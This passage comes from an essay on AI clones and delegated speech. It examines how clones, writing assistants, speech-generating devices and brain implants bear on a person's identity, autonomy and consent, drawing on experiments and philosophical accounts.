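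Maria sees herself as blunt and talks bluntly in meetings, so her personal and enacted layers match. Then her clone starts sending clients cheerful messages full of exclamation marks. What she appears to say no longer matches how she sees herself, and once clients expect a cheerful Maria, their relationships with her conflict with her self-image too. She could rewrite the clone's instructions or tell the clients that it misrepresented her. She could also change herself, either by starting to write cheerfully or by deciding that she was never very blunt.

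Many participants expected to become somewhat more like their clones. Some thought they would learn from conversations the clone had handled well. One said that picking up traits "you wanted to work on anyways" would be closer to personal growth than a challenge to one's identity. Participants also felt they would have to keep up whatever manner their friends had got used to in the clone. This seems more troubling, because a person might then have to act unlike themselves to appear consistent.

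The paper's claim in its abstract that users "tend to behave more like their clones" is too strong, because none of the participants had a clone running on their account and they were only predicting how they would behave. The participant quoted on the pressure to stay consistent was one of the 18 friends, and had no clone at all. The prediction is plausible, since people often try to live up to an image they have presented in public.

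### What happens when people meet their own clone?

A questionnaire that psychologists have used since 1996 could test the claim about self-image quite directly. The self-concept clarity scale, which *Twin-2K-500* reproduces in full, asks people how far they agree with 12 statements, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Ten of them describe confusion, such as "My beliefs about myself seem to change very frequently". For those ten, the scorer uses

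6 − answer,

so that strong agreement counts as 1 and a high score always means a clearer view of oneself. If clones fragment people's self-image, people who spend a few months with one should end up with lower scores than a comparison group. *Twin-2K-500* includes the scale only as one of its many questionnaires and doesn't make this comparison.

The experiments closest to this question measured related things, and their results are fairly reassuring. *Future You* (2024), a preregistered study of 344 people, tested an AI version of the user's older self. The system built it from each user's answers about their goals and personal qualities, and artificially aged their photograph. After one short chat, users reported less anxiety than the comparison groups and felt more connected to their future selves, which psychologists call future self-continuity. This connection is almost the opposite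 of fragmentation, although it came from talking to an additional version of oneself.

*Letters from Future Self* (2025) tried something similar with young adults thinking about their careers. One participant had felt disconnected from the person they would be in three years, and said the AI "helped bridge that gap".

Hearing a more fluent version of oneself could be less comfortable. In *AI Twin*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Korean adults to practise spoken English with an AI partner. Each time a learner spoke, the system repeated the remark in more fluent English, using either a clone of the learner's voice or a neutral synthetic one. One learner realised from the cloned voice that their intonation was less lively than they had thought. Another felt "a bit timid" about the gap between what they had said and the AI's version.

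But 13 of the 20 participants found the clone the most motivating of the three kinds of feedback, which included written corrections. Emotional engagement averaged 4.83 out of 6 with the cloned voice and 4.77 with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). An early prototype had combined a native speaker's delivery with the learner's vocal tone, and learners often found the result too fluent to recognise as their own voice. So people may stop identifying with an AI version of themselves if it improves on them too much.

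People can also react differently to the same kind of text. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied an AI that helped people see a troubling situation differently, a common technique in therapy. The AI wrote the new perspective in the first person, as if the participant were thinking it. Some participants treated it as a reflection of their own thoughts, others as an aspirational or alternative self, and others as a separate party whose suggestions they could judge. The first-person wording often made the new perspective easier to accept, which is useful in therapy but perhaps less so when the AI has misunderstood the person.

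All of these systems talked to the person or helped them practise, rather than speaking to clients or friends in their name. A helpful hour with a simulated future self is poor evidence about what it's like to discover six months of conversations an AI has held in your name. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), which tested clones of users as chatbots for mental health support, warns that a close relationship with one's own clone could threaten a person's sense of identity and individuality. It suggests that adolescents may be at greater risk because they are still forming an identity. The warning is a sensible reason for caution, but it is not a finding of the experiment.

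### When other people get the wrong picture

There is better evidence that clones can give other people a false picture of someone, because the friends in Liu and colleagues' study actually talked to them. One friend asked a participant's clone about the worst film it had ever seen. It answered *The Room*, a popular answer online, but the friend knew that the participant had never watched it and "would have a very particular answer". Other clones were much more enthusiastic than the people they imitated, and one friend compared the effect to being "catfished".

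These friends knew enough to be suspicious, but several said that a clone would shape their impression of a stranger much more. This fits the earlier finding that strangers are easier to satisfy than friends. Some listeners assumed that a clone must reflect what its owner is like, while others would keep the two separate and check anything important with the owner.

The people with clones were keen to correct mistakes, and said they would contact the listener, take responsibility and explain that the clone had not represented them accurately. But the listeners were much less keen to tell them about mistakes. Most said they would let a minor error pass to avoid an awkward conversation, and would raise an error only if it was serious and the friendship was close. People who barely know the person are the most likely to form a false impression and, if listeners behave as they predicted, the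 most likely to keep it.

### Several roles, one memory

Sceptics can point out, with Goffman, that people give incompatible impressions of themselves without AI. A teacher who is strict in class and silly at home does not want his pupils to see him at home. His pupils and his children would describe him in incompatible ways, but nobody thinks his identity has fragmented. Everyone gives incompatible impressions, so they can't be enough to fragment a person's identity.

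A clone might even do the opposite of fragmenting a person's identity, by treating everyone the same way. One of Liu and colleagues' participants pointed out that people tell a childhood friend things they would not tell a colleague they met a week ago, and that a clone might miss the difference. Researchers call it context collapse when audiences that a person normally keeps apart all get the same performance. The researchers worry that a clone could reduce a person with many sides to a single dimension. A person could reasonably object to that, but it's odd to call it fragmentation.

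Someone who thinks clones are different can reply that the teacher remembers both of his roles. If he promises his pupils a trip on the weekend of his daughter's birthday, he will notice the clash and do something about it. When a clone speaks for him in one of those roles, nobody has taken part in both conversations.

Brunet offers a way to describe how the person and the clone drift apart. In a slightly simplified form,

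σₜ₊₁ ~ K(σₜ, cₜ, xₜ).

Here σₜ is a person's state at time t, including their memories, dispositions and commitments, c is their situation, x is the events with lasting consequences for them, and K is how all of these change them. Even if a builder copied σ and K perfectly, Maria and her clone would meet different people and experience different events, so their states would differ after the first conversation. Brunet concludes that copying someone's state can only fork their life in progress, not duplicate it.

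Many clones work from a fixed archive, so their conversations don't change them. Such a clone doesn't build up a history of its own, and what it said survives only in the transcripts and the listeners' memories. For example, Maria's client may remember the chat with her clone better than either Maria or the clone does.

Whether anyone reconciles these histories depends on whether the person finds out about them. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, imagine a duplicate that stands in for someone in a close friendship with a woman called Eve. That person might not even know how the duplicate is treating Eve. In another example, a duplicate keeps a lonely grandparent company between video calls and sends the grandchild a daily summary. Voinea and colleagues think this could be better than some alternatives.

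Brunet proposes a more limited clone, which he calls a delegate. It handles one task, exists for a limited time and leaves a short record when it ends. Rachitsky could read such records much more easily than everything Lennybot says. But an accurate record can still omit important details. For example, a record might read "Talked about Eve's move" and leave out the clone's promise to help carry the furniture.

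### Does a coherent life require remembering everything?

Marya Schechtman's account of narrative identity suggests that the reply to Goffman is only partly right to assume that people hold their roles together by remembering them. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she argues that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as a continuing story. They don't have to tell the story to anyone or remember every episode, but they should be able to explain parts of it when asked, such as why they left a job. The story also has to fit the basic facts about the world, which rules out the story of a man who sincerely believes he is Napoleon.

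By this standard, Maria doesn't need to remember everything said in her name. She has forgotten most of the emails she sent five years ago, and her life still makes sense to her. A government minister whose office sends thousands of letters a year can say "my staff wrote that" without any loss of self. Maria can say that she set up a clone and it told a client something ridiculous. The conversation belongs in her story as something her software did, and she may have to apologise for it, but she doesn't have to explain why she said it.

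That works only while she can tell the clone's words from her own. Suppose Maria finds a message in which she forgives her brother for an old quarrel, and she can't remember whether she wrote it or approved an AI's draft late at night. She may be unable to say why she forgave him. Or she may invent a reason and believe it, as participants did in the choice-blindness experiments, which would leave her story coherent but partly false.

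If so, a drafting tool may threaten narrative identity more than a clone that openly talks to strangers. The clone's conversations are labelled as the clone's, but a draft that someone approved without much thought looks just like something they wrote. They are also the person most likely to treat it as a record of what they felt.

### Can an AI be part of the self?

Some people would welcome a blurred line between themselves and the AI. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. He looks up a museum's address in his notebook the way others would recall it from memory, so Clark and Chalmers count the address as one of his beliefs. On this view, an AI that drafts Maria's letters from her own notes might be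 part of how she thinks, and a person who has trouble speaking could be more fully themselves with such help.

Otto's notebook meets some demanding conditions, though. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it says. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, although Clark and Chalmers weren't sure this last condition was essential. A searchable archive of Maria's own notes does well on all of these conditions. Her clone does badly when it gives a client a new opinion while she is asleep, because she can't use that opinion in her own thinking and has never accepted it. So the argument gives much stronger support to AI that a person uses to think than to AI that speaks in their absence.

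Zhang, Villa and El Ali (2026), in *Is it Me?*, have built a prototype in which the user controls an avatar in virtual reality and answers a question from an AI character. The avatar then continues the answer with words from a language model. In the planned experiment, the avatar will speak in either a clone of the user's voice or a robotic one, and will repeat the user's point, improve it or argue for the opposite conclusion. Users will rate how much they felt in control and how much the words felt like their own.

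This would directly test whether people identify with AI speech that contradicts them. The avatar currently takes about 11.6 seconds to produce its speech, which may make it hard to mistake for oneself. The researchers also acknowledge that success would carry a risk, citing earlier findings that people mistake AI-written content for their own. They suggest that systems may need to label which words came from the user and which from the AI.

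### Do copies make a person less valuable?

Philosophers have also debated the fear of losing one's uniqueness in a separate argument. Danaher and Nyholm (2024), in *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*, start from the common view that a life is more valuable partly because each person is scarce. If so, duplicates may make people less valuable by making them less scarce. Danaher and Nyholm find this plausible at first sight, but set it against the view that scarcity is a tragedy because it limits what one person can do.

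For Danaher and Nyholm, whether a duplicate makes a person less scarce depends on the kind of scarcity. Instrumental scarcity is a person's inability to serve many purposes at once. A duplicate can reduce it, as when Alisa Cohn's clone advises people who can't afford her. This could increase the good she does, or it could flood the market with her advice. Intrinsic scarcity is the fact that each person is one of a kind, with experiences that nobody can copy. Danaher and Nyholm argue that duplicates don't reduce this kind and may even increase it.

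Voinea and colleagues agree that a duplicate almost certainly wouldn't share the person's consciousness, but they find the idea of intrinsic scarcity unclear. Sometimes it seems to mean that there is only one of each person, and sometimes that each person has a single point of view. They are more interested in relational scarcity, the limit on how many relationships someone can maintain and how deep these can be. A duplicate can increase the number of relationships but can't directly deepen them, because the special value of a friendship depends on both friends experiencing it. It might still save the person time to spend on the people they care about most.

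The interviews with social media users suggest that delegating small interactions to a clone to make time for important ones could backfire, because friends may consider the small ones important too. Several of the friends said they would be displeased if someone had a clone like and comment on their posts, because it would show a lack of effort.

Other philosophers reject the original argument altogether. Lundgren (2024), in *There is No Scarcity Problem*, argues that it has no support, though he thinks that if it were true, it would be among the most important insights in the ethics of technology because duplication is so easy. Sweeney, in *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, denies that avatars can make people less scarce but argues that using them can still undermine the value of being unique. Nyholm (2024), in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, replies to Lundgren and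 to Voinea and colleagues that the original question is about people both as unique individuals and as scarce resources.

A clone could compete with Cohn as a resource without making her any less of an individual or any less sure of who she is. It could replace some of what people pay her for, and her income might suffer. A poster of a painting may likewise satisfy someone who only wanted something for the wall, but it doesn't make the painting less scarce. Even a clone that substitutes well for someone's advice can be a poor substitute for the person, as it was for Lou Shipley's students.

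## Does being spoken for reduce or extend a person's autonomy?

Tom lets his AI agent answer invitations without checking with him, and has told it to keep Thursday evenings free for his children. When Ruth, a former colleague, invites him to her retirement dinner on a Thursday, the agent replies, "Tom is unable to attend." Tom would have declined too, but he would have said he was sorry and offered to take her to lunch. Whether the agent has made him less autonomous depends on what autonomy is, and philosophers define it in quite different ways.

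### Three accounts of autonomy

On the simplest account, people are autonomous when they control what happens in their name. Tom chose to let the agent handle his invitations, made the rule about Thursdays and can withdraw permission at any time. But he had no control over the sentence Ruth received, because he only saw it after she did. He would have a stronger complaint if he couldn't find out what the agent had sent, or couldn't switch it off without losing his email account.

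Other philosophers focus more on whose values the words serve than on who chose them. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want to be rid of the craving, and he acts freely when he acts on a desire he wants to be moved by. Tom enjoys parties, but he wants to act on his wish to be at home on Thursdays. The refusal therefore served him well, although its curtness didn't if he also cares about being kind to old friends. Frankfurt was writing about what moves a person to act, so his account has to be extended to cover a message that Tom never saw.

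John Christman adds that it matters how someone came to have a value. People are autonomous with respect to a value if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how they acquired it. Suppose Tom reads a year of his agent's refusals and comes to think that apologies waste everyone's time, much as some social media users in the clone study expected to become more like their clones. He now approves of the message to Ruth, which is enough to satisfy Frankfurt's account. Christman would ask whether Tom would keep his new view if he realised that it came from a default setting. Perhaps he would, since people can value a habit even if they acquired it by accident.

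Some philosophers, including Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited *Relational Autonomy* (2000), think a person's autonomy depends partly on how other people treat them. Mackenzie argues that autonomous people see themselves as entitled to make their own decisions and answer for them, which is hard to keep up when nobody else agrees. On this account, Tom's autonomy depends partly on how Ruth responds. He can explain himself if she rings to ask whether he is cross with her, but if she gives up on him or sends all her future questions to the agent, he loses someone he could have explained himself to.

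The softer message may not be the more autonomous one. Stoljar argues that a preference absorbed from an oppressive norm may not be autonomous, even if the person endorses it. Many women soften their refusals because people punish them for being blunt. If Tom were a woman who had learned to soften her refusals this way, the agent's curt reply might be closer to what she would say without that pressure.

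### When suggestions change the writer's mind

Tom's values stayed the same while his agent wrote to Ruth, but several experiments suggest that an AI can change people's views while helping them express them. This is a bigger problem for Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts of autonomy than a brusque email.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The other two groups had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the model to argue in one group that social media is good and in the other that it is bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or keep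 typing.

Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues express the size of such a difference as

d = (average with the assistant − average without it) / standard deviation.

Judges rated the posts from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good). The assistants moved the average rating by about 0.29, or half the standard deviation of 0.58 (d = 0.5).

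The participants then answered a survey about their own opinion, and the effect was smaller, at d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. In the group with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. An effect of 0.22 means that if one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who used the assistant will have the more favourable opinion about 56% of the time.

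Laziness explains only part of the model's influence on what participants wrote. They accepted just 11.5% of their sentences whole from the model, and even those who spent four to six minutes on their posts wrote more in line with it (d = 0.34). Only 30% of participants whose views differed from the model's recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, and only 10% of those whose views matched did.

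A larger follow-up by the same group found a similar shift on more serious subjects, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments, published in March 2026. Those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, and this included people who accepted none of the suggestions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they warned people about the bias both before and after the task, but "their attitudes about the issues still shifted".

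*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the effect on people who rejected every suggestion. It draws on interviews with 19 people as they watched replays of their writing sessions. Writers normally start by searching their memory for something to say. With the assistant, a sentence appeared before they had finished, and they began to ask themselves whether they agreed with it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Another disagreed with the assistant and argued against it point by point, so its suggestions still determined which points the participant addressed.

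Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and learning. The AI supplied about 31% of the average assisted essay but saved only about 7.5% of the time, presumably because people spent much of their time judging suggestions. They still felt in charge throughout. Two interviewees said that after about four sentences they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

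Someone who changes their mind after learning a good argument from a machine is no less autonomous than someone who learns it from a newspaper. One of the people interviewed was glad of the help because they hadn't thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. But a newspaper reader usually knows that they are reading someone else's opinion, while the people writing with the assistant thought they were expressing their own. They also had no way of knowing which arguments the assistant would never offer. Some would probably feel alienated from their new opinion, in Christman's sense, if they learned that a researcher had fixed the suggestions in advance.

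The experiments also exaggerate the problem in one respect, because the bias was deliberate and heavy. In the 2023 study, 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions took the intended side. Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions in the same session, so the shift may have worn off by the following week. An assistant that draws on its user's own archive might instead keep her holding opinions she would otherwise have outgrown.

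Naaman protects himself by writing down his own thoughts before he turns to an AI. This sensible habit protects his ideas better than his wording. Participants in a study by Röttger and colleagues also wrote out their opinions first, and most still preferred an AI paragraph that made them look more extreme.

People may knowingly give up their own wording. In the experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants who relied heavily on an AI rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without one did, but were about as satisfied with the result. Frankfurt could accept that, because a person need not care whether every piece of writing sounds like them, though the loss of voice would be more worrying in a letter to a friend.

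### Losing practice

A person who no longer has to form and defend a view may get worse at it. After five years of letting his agent decline invitations, Tom might find it harder to say no to someone's face. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call this kind of risk "autonomy erosion". They point out that a doctor or lawyer who decides for someone is accountable for the advice, and the client can question it, whereas an AI may give a single answer with opaque reasoning and no liability.

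Hardly anyone has systematically studied how repeated delegation affects people's ability to deliberate. Bhat and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing with an AI, but people can be less engaged in a task without losing the ability to do it. Executives have had secretaries write their refusals for a century without obviously becoming unable to refuse, though those secretaries did not also help them write to their wives. The concern that delegation weakens people's ability to deliberate is plausible, particularly for young people who haven't yet had practice at it, but it remains mostly a guess.

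### When an institution asks the model

The person an AI represents may not be the one using it. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient, Diego, who is being treated for depression and anxiety. His clinic builds a model of him from therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data, calls to a crisis line and records of his phone use. Diego never talks to the model himself. His therapist uses it to try out options before changing his treatment, such as whether a direct message about avoidance would motivate him or make him ashamed, and whether he would take his medication more reliably if his family got involved.

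This could spare him some painful trial and error. But suppose the model predicts that involving his family would help, and Diego says it would harm him. Bonagiri and colleagues say a simulation has "representational authority" when decision-makers treat its output as a proxy for the person. If the clinic treats the model this way, it might read Diego's objection as a symptom, when it should be a reason to correct the model.

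The model's mistakes could also be hard to detect. If it predicts that Diego will drop out of therapy, his clinicians may become guarded with him. If he then trusts them less and drops out, the prediction will look correct. Or he may miss appointments because the buses are unreliable. The model could predict his absences accurately but attribute them to low motivation, and an insurer with access to the model might charge him more on that basis.

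Diego is imaginary, and Bonagiri and colleagues don't show that any clinic works this way. Therapists have always guessed how patients will react, and a patient can be wrong about what will help him. Still, the clinic is asking two questions at once. Whether family involvement would improve his treatment is a matter of prediction, and a good model might answer it better than he can. Whether his family may learn about his depression is for Diego to decide, as long as he is capable of deciding, and no forecast can do that for him. (Models that predict the wishes of patients who can't decide raise a separate problem.)

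In a second invented case, a team lead called Maya has an AI twin that answers colleagues and attends minor meetings for her. Her managers like the quick replies. But the twin agrees to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly. If its messages become part of the data for the next version, the data will make Maya look even more easy-going.

### Speech for people who cannot speak

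Tom and Maya could have written their own messages, but for someone who can't speak, the alternative to a machine's voice may be silence or a relative who answers for them. Many such people use a speech-generating device, a form of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) that reads aloud what they type or select.

AAC devices let people speak, but slowly. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary speech at over 150 words a minute and some AAC systems at about 2. At 150 words a minute, a 20-word sentence takes 8 seconds; at 2, it takes 10 minutes. People who type faster may manage 12 to 18 words a minute, which is still slow enough that the conversation can move on before they finish.

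In *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues interviewed nine adults who use speech-generating devices in meetings. The researchers wanted to know how people might prepare AI agents to attend meetings for them, and reasoned that these nine already had years of experience preparing a machine to speak. Some type with a joystick or a head-controlled mouse, and one uses Morse code with switches and eye gaze. Answering a single interview question could take seven minutes. None of the nine used AI to generate their speech.

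They do most of their work before the meeting. They review the last discussion, study the agenda and try to predict what others will say, then write and store phrases. One participant, J, has a button for asking whether anyone wants further discussion before a vote. They also rehearse. If the device mispronounces a word, they misspell it until it sounds right, and they add commas to create pauses. Frank does this "so they see me as a professional".

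To get a turn during the meeting, some of them wave, hold the device up to the camera or play a loud noise. Jade starts by explaining how she communicates, because people otherwise keep asking her to unmute herself. Afterwards they fix what went wrong, usually by email. The host often ends the meeting while J is still typing, so J sends the rest of the comment later.

Stored phrases show that a person can approve words in advance without losing much control. The person chooses the words, checks how they sound and decides during the conversation whether to use them. Kadeem writes out how he expects a conversation to go but "can pivot if something changes". An AI clone that attends a meeting alone might have equally good notes, but the person it represents isn't there to change course.

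This preparation also affects whether others see the speaker as a person with something to say, as the relational account would predict. Jade and Frank have met people who talked to them like small children. The participants found that others thought them more competent when they used prepared phrases, which come out faster. After John had given major speeches, people asked him how the "so called machine" knew what to say. He fears that AI will strengthen the belief that people like him aren't expressing their own thoughts. Bank staff have already hung up on Kadeem because they thought he was an AI, although he had composed his words himself. The spread of artificial voices made it harder for him to deal with his bank.

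Fluency has a similar effect in writing. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20p at a time and asked how much they would entrust to the writer of a paragraph. Readers entrusted about 1.6p more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. The advantage was 0.6p where the AI had barely changed how the writer came across and 2.5p where it had changed this a great deal. So an AI can win its user a better hearing, but partly by giving listeners the wrong idea of who is talking, which Frank's commas don't do.

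### Speed against authorship

AI could shorten the wait by predicting whole sentences. Frisch and colleagues describe systems that might listen to the conversation, recognise who is present and offer complete replies. A device user could then answer in seconds. Jade doesn't want this, because she wants to use her own words. Others would accept it at least some of the time.

Jokes are the clearest case for trading control over wording for speed, because they rarely work once the conversation has moved on. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) cites earlier research in which AAC users gave up some control over their wording to deliver a humorous comment sooner. *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (2025) nonetheless concludes that, in most cases, AAC users put their agency ahead of timing. The two findings are compatible, since people may reasonably want speed for banter and their own words for an argument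 with a doctor.

Users are less free to reject a suggestion than they appear, because for some of them rejecting it takes much more effort than accepting it. Someone who writes 2 words a minute can accept a 12-word reply with one selection or spend six minutes writing a better one. Participants in the experiments on opinionated assistants could ignore suggestions by continuing to type, but the suggestions still influenced them. Frisch and colleagues note that users may accept longer predictions as they tire, and suggest that a system could respond by offering more of them. This would save effort, but the system would then supply the most words when users are least able to check them.

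*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes an AAC user's test of a language model trained on his own conversations. The user, lead author Weinberg, has communicated mainly by typing for over a decade. He recorded everything he said this way for seven months, fine-tuned the model on it and then used its suggestions every day for three months.

The project changed how he spoke even before the model existed, because he knew he was recording himself and avoided swearing and certain jokes. He then removed expressions that he didn't want a model to produce unprompted, so it learned from a politer version of him. The model captured his multicultural way of talking in daily conversation, but it sometimes suggested intimate details from his life in front of the wrong people. He could see these suggestions before anyone else did, whereas the owner of a clone that speaks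 independently could not.

This is one person's experience, and he can type on a full keyboard, so rejecting a bad suggestion is easier for him than for someone using a switch. The intimate suggestions are an example of context collapse, since he had said those private things to someone else.

### When a device reads the brain

With a brain implant for speech, the machine has to interpret what the person is trying to say in the first place. Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024), in *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, define user agency as "the reflection of user intention in system performance". Language models can improve the match by helping to turn a noisy signal into sensible words, but they can also worsen it. A common way to combine the two is to pick the words w with the highest score, where

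score(w) = p(signal | w) × p(w)^λ.

The first term measures how well the recorded brain activity fits the words. The second, p(w), is the probability a language model assigns to them, and λ is the weight the designer gives to the language model.

Suppose a woman tries to say "I loathe Ted". The signal fits those words twice as well as it fits "I love Ted", but the language model assigns the second sentence 50 times the probability. If the language model's weight, λ, is 1, the scores are in the ratio 2 to 50, and the device says "I love Ted". If λ is 0.1, the ratio is 2 to about 1.5, and the device says "I loathe Ted". However, with a low weight the device will make more mistakes in ordinary sentences.

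A strong language model's errors all lean towards what people usually say. People with unusual opinions, or who are angry when the model predicts politeness, have to work harder to be understood. Frisch and colleagues suggest that AAC systems could give the language model less weight when they detect many corrections. They also recommend testing whether people can produce sentences they expect the system to handle poorly, such as ones with rare names.

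Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, notes that implants are so involved in what a person does that the two can be hard to separate, which matters when someone needs to know who made a decision. Researchers have begun to add language models to spelling devices that read brain activity from outside the skull, according to Carìa (2025) in *Towards Predictive Communication*. Both works deal mainly with concepts and engineering, so the better evidence on how it feels to choose an AI's reply still comes from people who type.

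### When autonomy grows and when it shrinks

To judge whether an AI extends or reduces a person's autonomy, it is better to start with what the person could have done without it than with how much of the text it wrote. Tom's agent saved him a minute, but it meant he didn't send Ruth a kind word. A device that gets J's comment into a meeting before the vote lets J influence the outcome when J otherwise couldn't have, even if software finished the sentence. The same suggested reply can therefore extend one person's autonomy and slightly reduce another's.

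It also matters whether the person had something to say before the words appeared. J came up with the phrases, while the essay writers often started with the AI's sentence and then worked out whether they agreed. That isn't always a loss, since people sometimes recognise what they mean only when they see it written down. But this recognition is more convincing when they could easily have said something else, which may not be true for a tired person using a single switch.

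On Mackenzie and Stoljar's account, autonomy also requires other people to keep listening to the represented person, a condition that person can't meet alone. If Diego's clinic used its model to work out which questions to ask him, he might end up with more say in his treatment than he has now. If it used the model to avoid asking him, he would have less, however accurate the model's answers were.

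The same condition applies to people who would rather not use AI at all. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that people should be able to decline a digital twin without losing access to work, education or care. AAC users could face subtler pressure to use AI. If most of them start using it to answer in seconds, colleagues may become less willing to wait for Jade, who still wants to type every word herself.

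## What can a person consent to before the words exist?

A patient who agrees to an operation knows roughly what the surgeon will do, and someone who signs a letter can read it first. When Maria lets an AI clone answer her clients, she agrees to something much vaguer. The sentences it will produce in her name don't exist yet, and they will depend partly on questions her clients haven't thought of.

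### Is informed consent impossible?

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people cannot meaningfully consent to everything a generative system might produce from their data. They call this the scope problem, and their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Permission counts as consent only if the person is informed.
2. To be informed, they must be able to foresee what they are permitting.
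3. Nobody can foresee everything a generative system will produce.
4. So people can consent to the use of their data, but not to all the output.

Their example is a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings for audiobook narration. The resulting model could also make her voice deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice. She agreed to none of that, but if the company sells her voice to a political campaign, it breaks an agreement she fully understood. The example supports enforcing the limits of consent, but it doesn't show that her consent to audiobooks was uninformed.

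The next audiobook is a better test, because it falls within the agreement and the actor can't know what it will contain. A human narrator who signs up for an unfinished series faces the same uncertainty, but she can refuse to read a page when she reaches it. The model will read whatever the company gives it. So the actor might want a list of excluded subjects or the right to see each book first, terms she can negotiate without knowing what the text will be.

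The second step therefore looks too strict. People can consent to a kind of thing without foreseeing every instance of it. Pistilli and Trevelin seem to accept this elsewhere, since they praise Apple's health features for letting users control what data they share, with whom and for what purpose, even though nobody can foresee everything an app will infer from a year of heart-rate readings.

### Why a lawyer can speak for a client

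Lawyers, spokespeople and assistants all speak for others in words those others haven't seen. When a journalist asks an unexpected question, a company still considers its spokesperson to have permission to answer, because it knows what the job is and has some reason to trust the spokesperson to do it sensibly.

Much of this trust depends on the delegate noticing when the instructions don't cover the situation. Suppose a client tells her lawyer to reject any offer below £10,000, and the other side offers £9,000 and a public apology. A good lawyer will phone the client. The lawyer also risks her career if she invents a concession. Software can stop and ask too, but it has no career to risk, and it may not recognise that the apology matters.

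A clone can also make mistakes on a scale that no lawyer could. Suppose it says something its owner would reject in one conversation out of 1,000, which would be an excellent record for a person. If the rate is p, the chance of at least one such statement in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At Lennybot's 100 conversations a day, that chance reaches about 95% within a month, and the owner should expect around 36 misrepresentations a year without knowing what they will be. A patient who accepts a one-in-1,000 risk of nerve damage doesn't know whether it will happen to her either, but her consent is still informed if she knows the odds and how bad the damage could be. Maria could consent to her clone's unseen words in much the same way. She would need an error rate for her own clone, though, and the fidelity scores published so far don't give her one.

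Pistilli and Trevelin also mention an account of consent that handles unseen words better than their own argument does. Catherine Flick, following Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, treats informed consent as a "waiver of normative expectations". People normally expect surgeons not to cut them and strangers not to speak in their name. Consent waives one of these expectations, for particular people and purposes, and leaves the others in place. If Maria lets her clone arrange meetings, she waives her objection to software confirming Tuesday at ten in her name, but not her objection to it telling clients about her divorce. If it does tell them, she has grounds for complaint whether or not she could have predicted the sentence.

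This works less well where people have no settled expectations. For example, Maria and her clients may disagree in good faith about whether a clone that arranges meetings is also allowed to apologise for a late invoice.

### Danaher and Nyholm's permissibility principle

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who also wrote about duplicates and scarcity, proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle" in 2024. The name comes from the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release. They wanted a rule that most people could accept whatever their ethical theory. It says that creating and using a digital duplicate of someone is permissible if five conditions hold:

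- Consent: the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
- Positive value: it does at least some good. Amusing its owner on a lonely evening is enough, but tormenting someone is not.
- Transparency: the people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Mitigation: someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
- No need for the real person: there is no reason to think the situation calls for them. Danaher and Nyholm's example of a failure is a duplicate that chats to someone's spouse every evening because the person is busy.

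Danaher and Nyholm claim that using a clone is permissible if it meets all five of these conditions, but not that each condition is necessary. Some other argument might still justify a clone that fails one. A chatbot of John Stuart Mill might therefore be permissible, even though he is dead and can't consent.

Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* turns the principle into a stricter rule, a baseline checklist that forbids making a duplicate without authorisation. Danaher and Nyholm partly invite this reading by suggesting that a duplicate becomes less permissible the further it falls short of the conditions. That doesn't follow merely from the conditions being sufficient. Treating consent as close to necessary for living people seems right to me as a matter of ordinary morality, but it needs its own argument.

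### What informed consent would include

Danaher and Nyholm's consent condition requires that the person know who is copying them and why. They should be able to see the duplicate or talk to it before anyone else does, and to veto its use. They can withdraw consent at any time, and whoever runs the duplicate must ask again before changing its form or use.

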